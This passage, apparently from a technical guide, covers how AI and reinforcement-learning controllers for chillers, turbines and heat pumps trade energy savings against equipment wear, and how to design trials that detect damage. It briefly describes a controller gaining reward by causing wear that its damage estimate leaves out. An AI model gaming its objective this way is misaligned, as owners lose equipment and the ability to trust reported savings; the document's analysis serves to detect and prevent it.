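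*Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage* (2026) uses simulation to compare six ways of handling battery ageing. In the version that ignored ageing, the battery reached the end of its life early. According to the study, this version and one that only limited cycles both favoured short-term gains and made limited profit over the battery's life. This is some evidence for pricing ageing rather than limiting it, though a tighter cycle limit might have done better. Another version earned more in total by working the battery harder, but earned less for each percentage point of ageing. Minimising wear per unit of revenue is therefore a poor substitute for maximising lifetime profit.

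Leaving ageing out also distorts the reported savings. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings*, operating costs looked 34% lower in summer and 32% lower in winter when the researchers ignored battery wear. They call this result unrealistic. Some of the batteries belonged to electric cars, whose owners may not share in the building's savings even though their batteries wear. A similar conflict can arise when a supplier earns a share of the energy savings and the plant owner pays for the overhaul.

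### The Industrial Benchmark

Researchers who want to test controllers on a trade-off between operating cost and wear often use the Industrial Benchmark, a free simulator from the engineering company Siemens. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, based its difficulties on experience with systems such as gas and wind turbines, but it doesn't model any real plant. At each step, a controller adjusts three settings called velocity, gain and shift, while an outside demand changes the system's behaviour. The reward is

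−consumption − 3 × fatigue

so one unit of fatigue counts as much as three units of consumption.

The two costs conflict. According to the benchmark's equations, with demand at 70 and velocity and gain both at 50, lowering velocity to 40 cuts the underlying operating cost by 33% but raises basic fatigue by 24%. The effect of a change on consumption is spread over the fifth to ninth steps after it, with random noise added. Fatigue also depends on two hidden variables. If either passes a threshold, that variable grows by 10% a step, up to a cap, and keeps fatigue high until the controller moves back into a narrow safe range.

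Real damage is harder to manage than the benchmark's fatigue. The benchmark reports fatigue at every step, but few plants can measure damage directly. Fatigue in the benchmark is also a current level that can fall again, while metal fatigue only accumulates. A high score shows that a controller can balance a visible penalty against consumption, but it is much weaker evidence of how the controller handles damage that appears years later.

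The fatigue weight of 3 is a design choice, and owners may want to change it from day to day. Weber, Swazinna and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data*, trained a controller that takes the weight as an input, so a user can change it without retraining. Their example is a gas-turbine operator who wants maximum power when demand is high and less fuel use or wear at other times. Training used 200,000 steps of recorded random actions. In tests on the benchmark, a larger weight reduced fatigue and increased consumption. At the standard weight, the controller scored about as well as others trained for that weight alone.

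An adjustable fatigue weight helps when the cost of an overhaul changes, but it also lets someone under pressure to increase output set the weight to zero. The owner should record every change and who made it. A saving measured at a low fatigue weight doesn't show what the controller would save at a higher one.

Later work on the benchmark shows how much the weight matters. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined a learned controller with a conventional feedback loop. In their view, the standard reward is flawed because it encourages inaction. Their replacement mainly rewards keeping velocity at a target, and gives consumption and fatigue a weight of only 0.005 each. Scores under this reward can't be compared with earlier ones.

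The researchers trained each of three learning algorithms 50 times. Two of the algorithms, including the one that produced the best controller, either solved the problem or failed badly, depending on the run. They then fixed the gain and shift commands at the values the best controller had found and retuned the conventional loop to control velocity alone. This hybrid scored −203.46 in a 200-step test, compared with −204.92 for the best learned controller and −291.56 for the original loop, where numbers closer to zero are better.

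The hybrid may have increased fatigue, because its fixed command lowers gain to zero. In Hein and colleagues' equations, lowering gain from 50 to 0 with velocity and demand at 70 cuts the underlying operating cost by 71% but raises basic fatigue by 60%. The combined scores don't show how much operating cost and fatigue each changed, so a plant that copied this approach would need to report them separately.

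The method could still help protect equipment, because an engineer can examine two fixed settings before the plant uses them and estimate the damage they would cause. That is much harder with a neural network that may choose new settings at every step.

### Showing the controller the equipment's health

A controller can also take the equipment's condition as an input. It might then run a worn pump more gently than a new one, but only if its objective rewards doing so.

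In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Zuo trained simulated robots to work with weakened joints. A neural network estimated each joint's remaining strength from the previous ten steps, and the controller used the estimates to shift effort to stronger joints. On a running task, a controller with no training on weakened joints scored 237, one trained on them without the estimates scored 267, and one trained on them with the estimates scored 370.

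In another test, replacing the separate estimates with one overall health score reduced performance to 82% of the full method's. This suggests that a controller for a plant with several chillers needs a health estimate for each machine.

The experiment doesn't show that the controller would prevent damage, because the researchers set the strength of each joint and nothing the robot did could wear a joint out. If the objective rewards only energy savings, a chiller controller with the same information might avoid a worn machine if it is inefficient, but run it to failure if it is still efficient.

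Jha, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, put health into the objective as well. They simulated an electric motor whose shaft wears as it turns. At each step, a model predicted the shaft's remaining useful life on the assumption that the voltage would stay the same. Besides small penalties for current, speed and voltage, the reward included

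−50 × (desired remaining life − predicted remaining life)²

At full voltage, the shaft wore out in 3.4 seconds. The researchers wanted it to last 9 seconds, and after about 1,500 simulated runs, the controller learned to make it last roughly that long.

The example shows why regular penalties work better than a late one. With a discount factor of 0.95 and steps of 0.01 seconds, the controller's effective horizon was only 0.2 seconds. It could still manage a 9-second equipment life because it received a penalty at every step.

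But Jha and colleagues assumed that they knew exactly how the shaft wears. If a real shaft wore twice as fast as the model predicted, it would wear out well before the intended date. The penalty also applies when the part would last past that date, so a controller that did the same work with less wear could lose reward unless the other reward terms improved enough to make up for it. For most equipment, an owner would want to penalise only a life that is too short.

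### Using up equipment before retirement

Penalising unused life makes sense when equipment has a firm retirement date, for the same reason that it makes sense to run a catalyst hotter just before replacing it.

Suppose a plant will close in two years and its compressor has 12,000 starts left before the next overhaul (illustrative figures). The compressor could start 16 times a day until the plant closes without needing an overhaul. If the controller still charges $15 per start, it will reject every shutdown that saves $8. With five such shutdowns available each day, the owner would miss $29,200 in savings over the two years.

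The closing date may slip, so the charge shouldn't always fall to zero. If there is a 30% chance that the plant stays open and needs the overhaul as usual, the expected cost of a start is roughly 30% of $15, or $4.50. Shutdowns that save $8 are still worthwhile, but those that save $3 are not.

This reasoning applies to parts that the owner can safely run to the end of their life and couldn't sell or move to another site. It doesn't apply to a pressure vessel or a pipe carrying hot oil, whose failure could injure people. A part can also break down well before its estimated D reaches 1, so the owner should account for the risk of an unplanned outage in the last months.

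### A damage budget

Separate programs can handle the owner's long horizon and the controller's short one. A slow planner, which might be a monthly spreadsheet or an optimiser, sets a limit on the damage the equipment can accumulate before its next overhaul. The fast controller then saves as much energy as it can within that limit.

If a part has an estimated D of 0.40 and the owner wants to reach an overhaul in five years with D no higher than 0.90, the monthly budget is

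B = (0.90 − 0.40) / 60 = 0.0083

For the compressor with a life of 20,000 starts, that is 167 starts a month, or about 5.5 a day (all figures in this example are illustrative). A controller that looks only hours ahead could use them all in the first two weeks on small savings, leaving none for a valuable shutdown later in the month.

To avoid this, the planner can give the controller a price per start and adjust it each day:

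new price = old price + s × (starts used so far − starts planned so far)

where s sets how quickly the price responds, and the price can't fall below zero. If the controller is ahead of plan, the price rises and it accepts only the more valuable shutdowns. The price eventually settles near the value of the least valuable shutdown that fits within the budget. If that is $11, another start is worth $11 in energy savings. Should the owner find that one costs only $7.50 in overhauls, the budget is too tight.

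Unused planned starts should carry over from month to month. Otherwise the price of a start may drop to zero in the last days of a quiet month, and the controller will use up starts to save a few cents.

Wiebe, Cecílio and Misener (2018), in *Data-driven optimization of processes with degrading equipment*, developed a detailed version of this arrangement for factories that choose among several operating modes, some of which wear equipment faster. Their optimiser makes an exact schedule for the near future and a rougher plan for the months beyond, with only the number of times each task will run. It counts the cost of every planned maintenance job and adds

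maintenance cost × (damage at the end of the schedule / damage at failure)

for each unit. A schedule that leaves a reactor 60% worn therefore carries 60% of the cost of its next maintenance. Without this term, the optimiser could make a schedule look cheaper by leaving the wear for the next one.

Damage rates are uncertain, so the optimiser can also be run with each rate set higher than expected. For a simulated plant with four units and average demand, guarding against some of the uncertainty required 22% more maintenance jobs than planning with expected rates. Guarding against almost all of it required 56% more. With demand near the plant's capacity, the increase was 64%.

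Wiebe and colleagues propose choosing the amount of caution that minimises

planned cost + Σ (probability of failure × cost of failure)

where the sum covers all the units. A cheap pump with a spare beside it may need no margin at all, while a reactor whose failure stops the plant may justify most of the 56%.

A budget still needs a good damage model. If each start does twice the estimated damage, the controller will stay within its allowance and still wear the compressor out too soon. The planner has to correct D after every inspection and recalculate the budget. Wiebe and colleagues also assume that maintenance makes a unit as good as new, which is often true of a cleaned heat exchanger but not of a cracked pipe repaired by welding.

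### Limits or prices

Some engineers prefer operating limits because they are easy to check. Anyone with the log can see whether a compressor started more than six times in a day. To audit a penalty for wear, a reviewer has to examine the damage model, the overhaul cost and whether the controller found the cheapest strategy. A limit also holds when the controller makes poor choices within it, whereas the effect of a penalty can depend on the learning algorithm. In the heat-pump simulation described earlier, the same penalty per start led one algorithm to avoid starts completely and another to make up to four times as many as the baseline.

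The main weakness of a limit is that it puts no cost on wear until the limit is reached. If six starts are allowed, a controller may make six shutdowns that save $2 each in the morning and be unable to make one that saves $40 in the evening. If the objective charged $15 per start, the controller would reject the first six and accept the last. An optimiser also tends to run at a limit that a human operator would rarely approach, so a limit that was safe to reach occasionally may be too loose for running there all day.

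Choosing a penalty value can be difficult. Luo and colleagues found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" for the chiller trials, though they were discussing limits on sensor readings in general, where small violations were acceptable, rather than equipment wear. A penalty for wear may be easier to set because an overhaul has a known cost, but someone still has to estimate how much sooner each start makes the overhaul necessary.

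An owner who can't name a price for a compressor start may find it easier to say whether they would restart the compressor to save $5, or $20. The amount at which they switch from no to yes is a rough price. Existing limits also imply prices. If a rule blocks a shutdown that would save $8, it implies that a start costs at least $8. If other rules on the same machine imply $2 or $200, at least one of the rules probably needs revising.

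Setting a limit also doesn't ensure that the controller will stay within it. Luo and colleagues could guarantee limits on the settings that the controller sent, but not on future sensor readings, because the controller could only predict those readings and its predictions could be wrong. A cap on starts or on a temperature setpoint can therefore be guaranteed, but a cap on the actual temperature of a pipe wall needs a separate trip or alarm outside the AI controller.

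A penalty on estimated damage carries a greater risk of gaming than a limit on an indicator, because the controller can gain by operating in ways that cause damage the estimate leaves out. A limit creates the same incentive only once the controller reaches it. But a limit also depends on an estimate of damage. Someone chose six starts a day instead of twelve because of a belief about wear, and unless they wrote that belief down, nobody can correct it when new inspection results arrive.

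The choice between limiting damage and putting a price on it in the objective depends largely on how the damage grows and how serious a failure would be. If harm rises steeply beyond some point, or could injure people, a limit is safer because a small error in the price could be disastrous. If each start or degree adds a similar amount of damage and the owner can replace the part, a price usually wastes less. Most plants have both kinds of damage, so an owner can set fixed limits on pressure, metal temperature and switching rate, price ordinary wear within them, and use inspections to adjust the price. If no one trusts the damage model enough to set a price, it is better to start with tight limits that keep operation close to past practice, though this gives up some of the energy saving.

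## Designing a trial that can detect damage

Alternating two controllers daily on one machine works well for comparing energy use but badly for comparing damage. The effect of Monday's settings on the meter has mostly faded by Tuesday, but a crack that grew on Monday is still in the metal. Over the whole trial, the damage added is

D(end) − D(start) = r_AI × t_AI + r_base × t_base

where r is each controller's damage rate and t is the time it ran. Inspections before and after the trial give only the left-hand side, which isn't enough to find two rates. If a pipe wall loses 0.05 mm in 90 days of daily alternation (an illustrative figure), both controllers may have corroded it at 0.2 mm a year, or one at 0.1 and the other at 0.3.

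Statisticians call this on-off design a switchback experiment. In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) analysed systems in which an action's effect after a time s shrinks in proportion to exp(−s/t_mix), where a larger t_mix means the effect fades more slowly. If the data just after each switch are discarded, halving the estimate's error takes slightly more than four times as much data, rather than about eight times. If a chiller plant's t_mix is 30 minutes (an illustrative value), less than 2% of the effect remains after the two hours that Luo and colleagues dropped.

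Hu and Wager's assumption doesn't hold for damage, which accumulates or persists, so no discard period is long enough. Medicine has a similar rule for crossover trials, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn. According to *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials*, they are most appropriate when effects are short-lived and reversible. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* adds that the patient's condition should stay stable throughout.

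A trial that switches between controllers daily can still compare the starts, temperature swings and valve reversals under each one. A damage model can then estimate each controller's damage rate from them.

Longer turns sometimes allow a direct comparison between controllers. In a week, an electrical-resistance probe would lose 0.0019 mm of metal at a corrosion rate of 0.1 mm a year and 0.0058 mm at 0.3 mm a year. These losses are about 8 and 23 times the smallest that the probe described earlier can detect. The comparison works only if the corrosion rate adjusts soon after each handover. If a protective film takes weeks to form or dissolve, one controller's turn will affect the next one's reading.

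### Keeping each controller's damage separate

| Design | What separates the damage | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched parallel machines | Each machine keeps one controller throughout | The machines may differ or shift load to each other | Fouling, catalyst decay |
| Random assignment across a fleet | Chance decides which controller each machine keeps | Needs many similar machines | Failures and repair costs |
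| Before and after on one machine | The controllers run in separate long periods | Season, feed and the machine's age also change | Single plants with long records |
| Removable test pieces | Each piece is exposed under only one controller | The piece may differ from the equipment | Corrosion, some deposits |

The two matched machines should be the same model, with similar ages and repair histories, and engineers should clean both just before the trial. They should toss a coin to choose which one the AI controller runs, because a manager might otherwise give it the machine in better condition. Running both under the baseline controller first shows how much they differ under the same control.

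A single pair is still weak evidence, because small differences in steel or assembly can affect wear more than the controller does. With five pairs, if the controller had no effect on wear, the AI-run machine would wear more in every pair in only about 3% of trials.

Parallel machines can also interfere with each other. If two chillers cool the same building and the AI controller runs its chiller lightly, the chiller under the baseline controller has to work harder. Wear that the AI controller caused would then count against the baseline controller. Engineers can prevent this by giving each machine a fixed share of the load, but then the trial no longer tests how the AI controller divides load between machines. To test a controller that decides which machines run, engineers need to compare whole plants.

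An owner with many similar plants can assign controllers at random. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops designs that switch several units in a balanced pattern while allowing for effects that carry over from one period to the next. These designs could make a fleet's energy comparison more precise, but each switched machine would still accumulate damage from both controllers. The owner could alternate controllers on some machines to measure energy and keep each of the others on one controller throughout to measure damage.

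A before-and-after comparison is often the only option for a single large plant. It should compare damage rates, because total damage can only be higher by the second period. The rate may also rise without a change of controller, since a growing crack lengthens faster each month and a refinery's crude may become more corrosive. Returning to the baseline controller for a third period helps to check for this, if each period is long enough to measure a rate.

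Test pieces suit trials in which the controllers alternate in long turns. A technician can keep two sets of corrosion coupons and put each set in the pipe only while its controller is running. For fouling, a small heated tube fed from the main pipe can collect deposits at a chosen wall temperature, but it will represent the main exchanger only if its temperature and flow follow the changes the controller makes there.

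### A month-long comparison in one house

One field trial shows what the usual designs leave out. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested the two methods on the heat pump of an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. They ran model predictive control in February and March 2023 and reinforcement learning in January and February 2025. After they removed days with communication faults or less than 20 hours of operation, each method had 23 usable days, and the baseline, in which the occupants chose the thermostat settings, had 65.

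At the same outdoor temperatures, reinforcement learning used about 22% less energy than the baseline (95% interval 14% to 30%), and model predictive control used 20% less. Some of these savings came from keeping the house cooler. When the researchers compared days with the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the savings fell to 7% for reinforcement learning and 13% for model predictive control.

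Mulayim and colleagues report energy, comfort and engineering labour, but not the number of compressor starts or any measure of wear. Their closest evidence is an example cold day for each controller, in which the baseline turned on the electric backup heater three times, model predictive control once, and reinforcement learning only at 9 a.m.

The controllers' commands couldn't have revealed compressor cycling. Each controller sent the thermostat one setpoint an hour, and the thermostat switched the heat pump on and off based on its own sensor. It often stopped the heating earlier than the controller had predicted. Counting compressor starts would have required frequent readings of the compressor's power or a sensor on its motor.

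Inspecting the heat pump afterwards would have revealed little about the wear each controller caused, because all three had run the same machine, which was two years older by the time the last one took over. At ten starts a day, 23 days would use only 0.15% of the 150,000-start compressor life that Ahmed and colleagues assumed.

### How many failures a trial needs

Comparing breakdowns across a fleet avoids the need for a damage model, but it takes a long time. Bosomprah (2013), in *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens*, gives a formula for comparing two disease rates that works equally well for machine failures:

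machine-years per group = (z_α + z_β)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the yearly failure rates under the two controllers. The value z_α sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which can detect only an increase. The value z_β sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.842 for 80% power.

Suppose, for illustration, that each machine fails 0.1 times a year under the baseline controller and 0.2 times under the AI controller. Each group then needs 6.18 × 0.3 / 0.01, or about 185 machine-years, which takes more than four and a half years with forty machines per group. A two-sided test, which can also detect a decrease, uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 and needs about 235 machine-years per group.

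| Yearly failures per machine, baseline and AI | Machine-years needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 62 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 185 |
| 0.1 and 0.15 | 618 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 1,855 |

*Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* includes a formula that compares the logarithms of the failure rates. It gives about 193 machine-years for the main example, so the choice of formula matters far less than the assumed failure rates. Some machines are also more failure-prone than others, which increases the number of machine-years needed.

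A 90-day trial with forty machines in each group gives only about ten machine-years per group. As a rule of thumb, if no machine fails in N machine-years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly failure rate is about 3/N. So even if none of the AI-run machines failed, their true failure rate could be as high as 0.3 a year, three times the baseline rate.

A trial's ability to detect damage depends on the number of failures. Bosomprah points out that a vaccine trial with 3,000 children in each group is small if only about 20 in the control group are likely to fall ill. The 185 machine-years would produce about 19 failures under the baseline controller and 37 under the AI controller. Testing heavily worn machines would produce more failures sooner, but the result might not apply to new ones.

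Counting a more frequent event also reduces the machine-years needed. If emergency trips doubled from two to four a year, about nine machine-years per group would be enough to detect the increase. The owner would then need evidence that those trips cause or predict the damage in question.

The formula treats the failure rate as constant from the first day. In principle, 750 machines per group running for 90 days would provide the same 185 machine-years as 40 running for more than four years. But cycling damage can take years to cause failures, as in the power-station example, so the larger, shorter trial could easily miss it.

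### How long a decline takes to show

A gradual loss of performance is much easier to detect than a change in failure rates, because every day's reading adds information. As an illustration, suppose two parallel heat exchangers start clean, but the one under the AI controller loses an extra 2% of its heat-transfer coefficient each month. Suppose also that daily readings on each exchanger have independent random errors of 5%.

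The engineer fits a straight line to each exchanger's readings and compares the slopes. Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, gives the standard error of one slope for ecologists tracking animal populations. For the difference between two slopes it becomes

SE = σ × √(24 / (n(n² − 1)))

where σ is the error of one reading and n is the number of daily readings. With 30 readings, SE is 0.149% a day, or 4.5% a month. The signal of 2% a month is only 0.45 times its standard error. With 90 readings, SE falls to 0.86% a month and the ratio rises to 2.3.

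The ratio increases roughly with n^1.5, so making a trial three times as long makes the ratio about five times as large. A one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs a ratio of about 2.5, which takes 94 days to reach. A one-month trial would detect the decline about one time in eight.

In practice, as with the catalyst readings, one day's error often carries over to the next, and a run of high or low readings looks like a trend. Engineers can describe this by φ, the correlation between one day's error and the next day's. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, studied the problem in long atmospheric records. For a given size of error, correlation multiplies the standard error of a slope by about

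√((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))

and the time needed to detect a trend by about the cube root of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

| Length of trial | Signal ÷ SE, independent errors | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 3 months | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 months | 6.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Days needed for 80% power | 94 | 136 | 196 |

The correlation φ has to be estimated from earlier data, so the planned trial length is uncertain. If an engineer estimated φ as 0.5 from 60 daily readings, the method of Weatherhead and colleagues would give a required length of about 100 to 180 days. Taking more readings each day may help less than expected, since Gerrodette warns that measurements taken close together may not be independent.

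Comparing machines that run in parallel recovers some of the lost precision. If half the variance in the readings comes from weather and feed that affect both exchangers equally, that half cancels out. The three-month ratio then rises from 2.3 to 3.3 if daily errors are independent.

A sudden jump in the measurements partway through a trial makes the slope harder to estimate. If engineers clean an exchanger halfway through, they have to estimate the size of the jump as well as the slope. This doubles the standard error of the slope, so the trial has to run about 59% longer to reach the same precision. Weatherhead and colleagues found that changing an instrument can add 50% or more to the time needed to detect a trend.

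### Inspecting and calibrating first

The work should begin with an inspection of every machine in the trial to record wall thickness at marked spots, existing cracks, deposits and catalyst activity. Engineers should also clean the exchangers they will compare and install probes early enough for protective films to form.

A careful starting measurement can shorten the trial. In the exchanger example, the engineer estimates both the initial gap between the machines and the slopes from the same noisy readings. If the engineer knew the gap exactly, the ratio would double, to 0.9 after one month and 4.7 after three. Extra readings therefore help more in the first days, before much fouling occurs, than in the middle of the trial.

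Calibration matters because sensors drift over the same months that equipment degrades. When only one chiller was running at the chiller plants, the water leaving it should have been at nearly the same temperature as the water in the shared supply pipe. Luo and colleagues plotted the two readings and found that they drifted apart, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. If a sensor needs adjusting during a trial, a technician should record readings from a reference instrument immediately before and after to measure the jump.

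### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the AI controller receives live readings and recommends settings, but the baseline controller still runs the plant. This lets engineers look for harmful behaviour before any equipment is at risk. They run the recommendations through a simulator and apply the damage models to the simulated temperatures, pressures and flows.

The simulator has to let the AI controller respond to the results of its own actions. Suppose the baseline keeps a chiller running all afternoon while the AI controller repeatedly recommends switching it off, so the log of recommendations contains no starts. If the AI controller were running the plant, the building would warm up after half an hour, the controller would restart the chiller, and the cycle might repeat six times before evening. Engineers should take only the weather, cooling demand and starting conditions from the live plant,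 and simulate everything that follows from the controller's choices.

Simulations of wind turbines also suggest testing controllers under several wind patterns, and using the same patterns for both controllers to make the comparison fairer. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) ran each simulation with five random wind patterns because the estimated fatigue loads depend on the pattern.

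The second precaution is to check each component separately. In *LIDAR-Assisted Exact Output Regulation for Load Mitigation in Wind Turbines* (2019), two new controllers reduced lifetime fatigue loads in general without reducing power, but one increased the twisting of the main shaft and the sideways bending at the tower's base. Lifetime estimates also depend on how often each wind speed occurs, so an owner who runs shadow mode only in spring should add simulated summer and winter conditions before comparing the totals.

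Shadow mode can't show how the plant would respond to settings that the baseline never uses. At the chiller plants, the baseline's settings varied so little that the learned model could often predict the records well without taking them into account. Good predictions in shadow mode would therefore have been weak evidence about the AI controller's choices. Luo and colleagues tested the model for this problem by changing one input at a time, such as raising or lowering the chilled-water setpoint by 0.5 °F, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with the expected one.

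Shadow mode also produces no extra damage to measure, so it can't confirm the damage model. It can't show how the controller will behave after learning from its own actions. The chiller controller retrained every day, so the version running in the last week differed from the one engineers had approved. Shadow mode is useful for rejecting a controller, but a low damage estimate justifies only a cautious trial on the real plant.

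### Running the trial

The first live trial should keep the AI controller within a restricted range of settings, usually close to those the baseline has used safely. This protects the equipment but makes any difference in damage harder to detect. If the narrower range halves the extra fouling in the earlier example, from 2% to 1% a month, the trial needs to run for about 150 days instead of 94. A finding of no extra damage would apply only within that range.

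Engineers should log stress often enough to capture the shortest cycle that could cause damage. If a valve can swing back and forth in 20 seconds, readings every two seconds give about ten points per swing. Saving 100 signals every second for 90 days takes about 6 gigabytes at 8 bytes per reading, so storage is seldom a good reason to keep only averages. Engineers should also timestamp each start, trip and change of direction.

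The log also needs to record the setting the equipment actually received. Faults in outside software and measuring systems interrupted the reinforcement-learning controller in the Indiana house five times, for about seven days in total. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat to confirm each command. Without that check, an engineer could attribute equipment stress to a controller whose commands never arrived. The log needs to include the software version too, particularly if the controller keeps learning.

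The owner should write down the stopping rules and cleaning dates before the trial starts. For trials on single patients, *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians* advises specifying in advance, where possible, the reasons for stopping early. A plant might stop the trial if a corrosion probe exceeds 0.2 mm a year for two weeks, or if estimated fatigue damage reaches a month's allowance in ten days (illustrative limits).

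Checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks, each using a two-sided 5% test, the risk is about 14%. An owner may accept this if stopping the trial would cost little and the damage would be permanent, or may require stronger evidence at the early checks.

The energy saving may be clear within a month while the fouling comparison still needs two more months, so the trial plan should rule out ending the damage measurement early because of good energy results.

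Both exchangers need cleaning on the same dates and by the same method, preferably only at the start and end of the trial. If operators have to clean one early for safety or production reasons, that counts as a result, and they should record the date, cost and amount of deposit removed.

### When to inspect afterwards

By the earlier rule that the expected difference should be at least twice the measurement error, the time to wait before an inspection is

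t = 2 × (error in the comparison) / (difference between the damage rates)

In the earlier corrosion example, this is two years for a hand-held gauge and 73 days for fixed sensors. Inspecting with the gauge before two years have passed can still reveal unexpected damage.

Inspectors should measure the marked spots again with the same instruments and, if possible, at the same metal temperature. They should also check places that the damage models predicted to be safe. Technicians can weigh deposits and coupons at the end of the trial, but inspections for cracks and internal wear may have to wait until a planned shutdown.

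If a machine has to run between the end of the trial and its inspection, it should keep the controller it had during the trial, provided that this is safe. If it switches controllers, the inspection will find damage from both. If the AI controller can't stay in use after the trial, the baseline controller should run all the machines, and logging should continue so that engineers can estimate how much damage the extra months added.

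### Accelerated ageing tests

An owner who can't wait years for an inspection may test spare parts under harsher conditions. The test raises the temperature, load or rate of cycling until parts fail within weeks, and engineers convert the result into a life under normal operation. For a process driven by temperature, the conversion factor comes from the Arrhenius equation, as in the catalyst examples:

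AF = exp[(E/R_g) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Raising the test temperature from 60 °C to 90 °C speeds up thermally activated damage by a factor of 4.4 if the activation energy is 50 kJ/mol and 19.7 if it is 100 kJ/mol. A 30-day test could therefore represent about four months of use or about 19 months.

The result can also point to the wrong controller. Suppose, for illustration, that a part can fail by corrosion (E = 50 kJ/mol) or by hardening of its seal (E = 100 kJ/mol). The AI controller doubles the corrosion rate and halves the hardening rate.

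| | Corrosion, share of life used per year | Seal hardening, share of life used per year | Time to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline at 60 °C | 10% | 5% | 10 years |
| AI controller at 60 °C | 20% | 2.5% | 5 years |
| Baseline in the 90 °C test | 44% | 99% | 12.2 months |
| AI controller in the 90 °C test | 89% | 49% | 13.5 months |

In the test, the part lasts slightly longer under the AI controller's conditions than under baseline conditions, but in the plant it lasts half as long. The results differ because heat speeds up hardening much more than corrosion, so the baseline part fails from a different cause in the test than in the plant.

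Speeding up cycles causes other errors. A machine that starts four times a day makes 29,200 starts in 20 years, and a test rig that starts every ten minutes could repeat them in about seven months. But if the metal cools through only 60% of its normal range between starts and the fatigue exponent m is 5, the test does only as much fatigue damage as about 2,270 normal starts, or a year and a half of use. The test also leaves out the long hot periods in which creep develops and the idle nights in which moisture corrodes the metal.

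An accelerated test is more likely to predict life in service when it changes only one condition and the part still fails in the same way. Engineers can run the test at three temperatures and check whether the logarithm of life forms a straight line against 1/T, where T is absolute temperature. A bend in the line suggests that a different process has taken over. They can also compare the broken parts with parts that failed in service. If the cracks started at a weld in the plant but at a bolt hole on the rig, that is a strong reason not to use the test's estimate of life.

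Replaying two controllers' recorded temperatures and loads on identical parts is often a better way to compare them than a simple overload test. Engineers can shorten quiet periods that they have good reason to think harmless, while keeping the size and speed of each swing. The replay takes longer, but it preserves the difference between the controllers' mixes of large and small cycles.

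## Judging the saving and extending operation in stages

When an AI controller saves money with a strategy that nobody at the plant has tried, the owner needs to know whether it is cutting waste or shortening the equipment's life. Working out what the controller does differently usually gives a good idea of which.

### Tracing the saving to its source

Engineers can compare the two controllers' settings in similar weather and at similar load and list every action that differs. For each action, they estimate the saving, identify the physical loss it removes and check the stress logs for a change. The list for a chiller plant that saves $50,000 a year might look like this (all figures in this section's examples are illustrative).

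| What the AI controller does differently | Yearly saving | Loss removed | Change in stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests colder water from the cooling towers | $20,000 | Chillers move heat across a larger temperature difference than necessary | Tower fans work harder, chillers less hard |
| Raises a chiller's setpoint to allow for a faulty sensor | $10,000 | Water colder than the building needs | None |
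| Stops a lightly loaded chiller for an hour at a time | $15,000 | Power that the chiller and its pumps use at low load | Four more starts a day |
| Unexplained | $5,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

The first two actions resemble ones from the 2021 chiller trials. Luo and colleagues picked out a few moments with similar weather, load and number of running chillers, and found that the plant used less power when the tower water was colder. They also describe a chiller whose own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe. With a 45 °F setpoint, the supply sensor read 43 °F, so the AI controller set the chiller to 47 °F.

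That counts as a removed loss only if the supply sensor was right. If the chiller's sensor was right, the building received 47 °F water, 2 degrees over its limit, and the saving came from cooling the building less. A technician with a reference thermometer could find out which sensor was right.

Measuring each action's share of the saving takes much longer than measuring the total. The number of days needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an action that produces a third of the saving takes about nine times as long to detect. Luo and colleagues found it infeasible to test parts of their controller separately during the live trials. Engineers can still test the largest actions by programming them into the baseline controller one at a time. If a lower tower setpoint alone produces most of the saving, the owner may not need the AI controller.

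The shares may also not add up to the total. For example, colder tower water makes each chiller more efficient, so stopping one saves less.

### Why neither test is conclusive

If removing a loss explains the whole saving and no measured stress has changed, the improvement is probably real. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) quotes an operator at a Google data centre who watched an AI controller use winter conditions to make colder water than normal. That saving has a clear physical source, because cold outdoor air did work that machinery would otherwise have done.

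Even if a saving has a good explanation, the way it was achieved may change the stress on the equipment. Operators using an earlier version of the Google system, which only gave advice, learned from it to spread the cooling load across more machines. The saving probably comes from pumps and fans using much less power at low speed, but more machines then accumulate running hours.

Some apparent waste protects equipment. A boiler kept warm overnight burns extra fuel but avoids a cold start, and extra amine circulation keeps the amine's acid gas loading down. The stress log may not include the kind of damage this waste was preventing.

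Engineers can also forbid the extra switching or heat and check whether the saving remains. If it disappears, it likely came from shortening the equipment's life. In the table, forbidding the extra stops would reduce the saving by $15,000, to $35,000.

But stopping a chiller that nobody needs saves electricity, and four more starts a day may cost less than that electricity is worth. The saving may also shrink because the controller never trained under the new rule. Retraining fixes that, but the controller may then recover the saving in a way the test doesn't forbid, such as slowing the water. An owner can use these tests to decide which damage to estimate, but still has to compare the cost of that damage with the saving.

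### Break-even life

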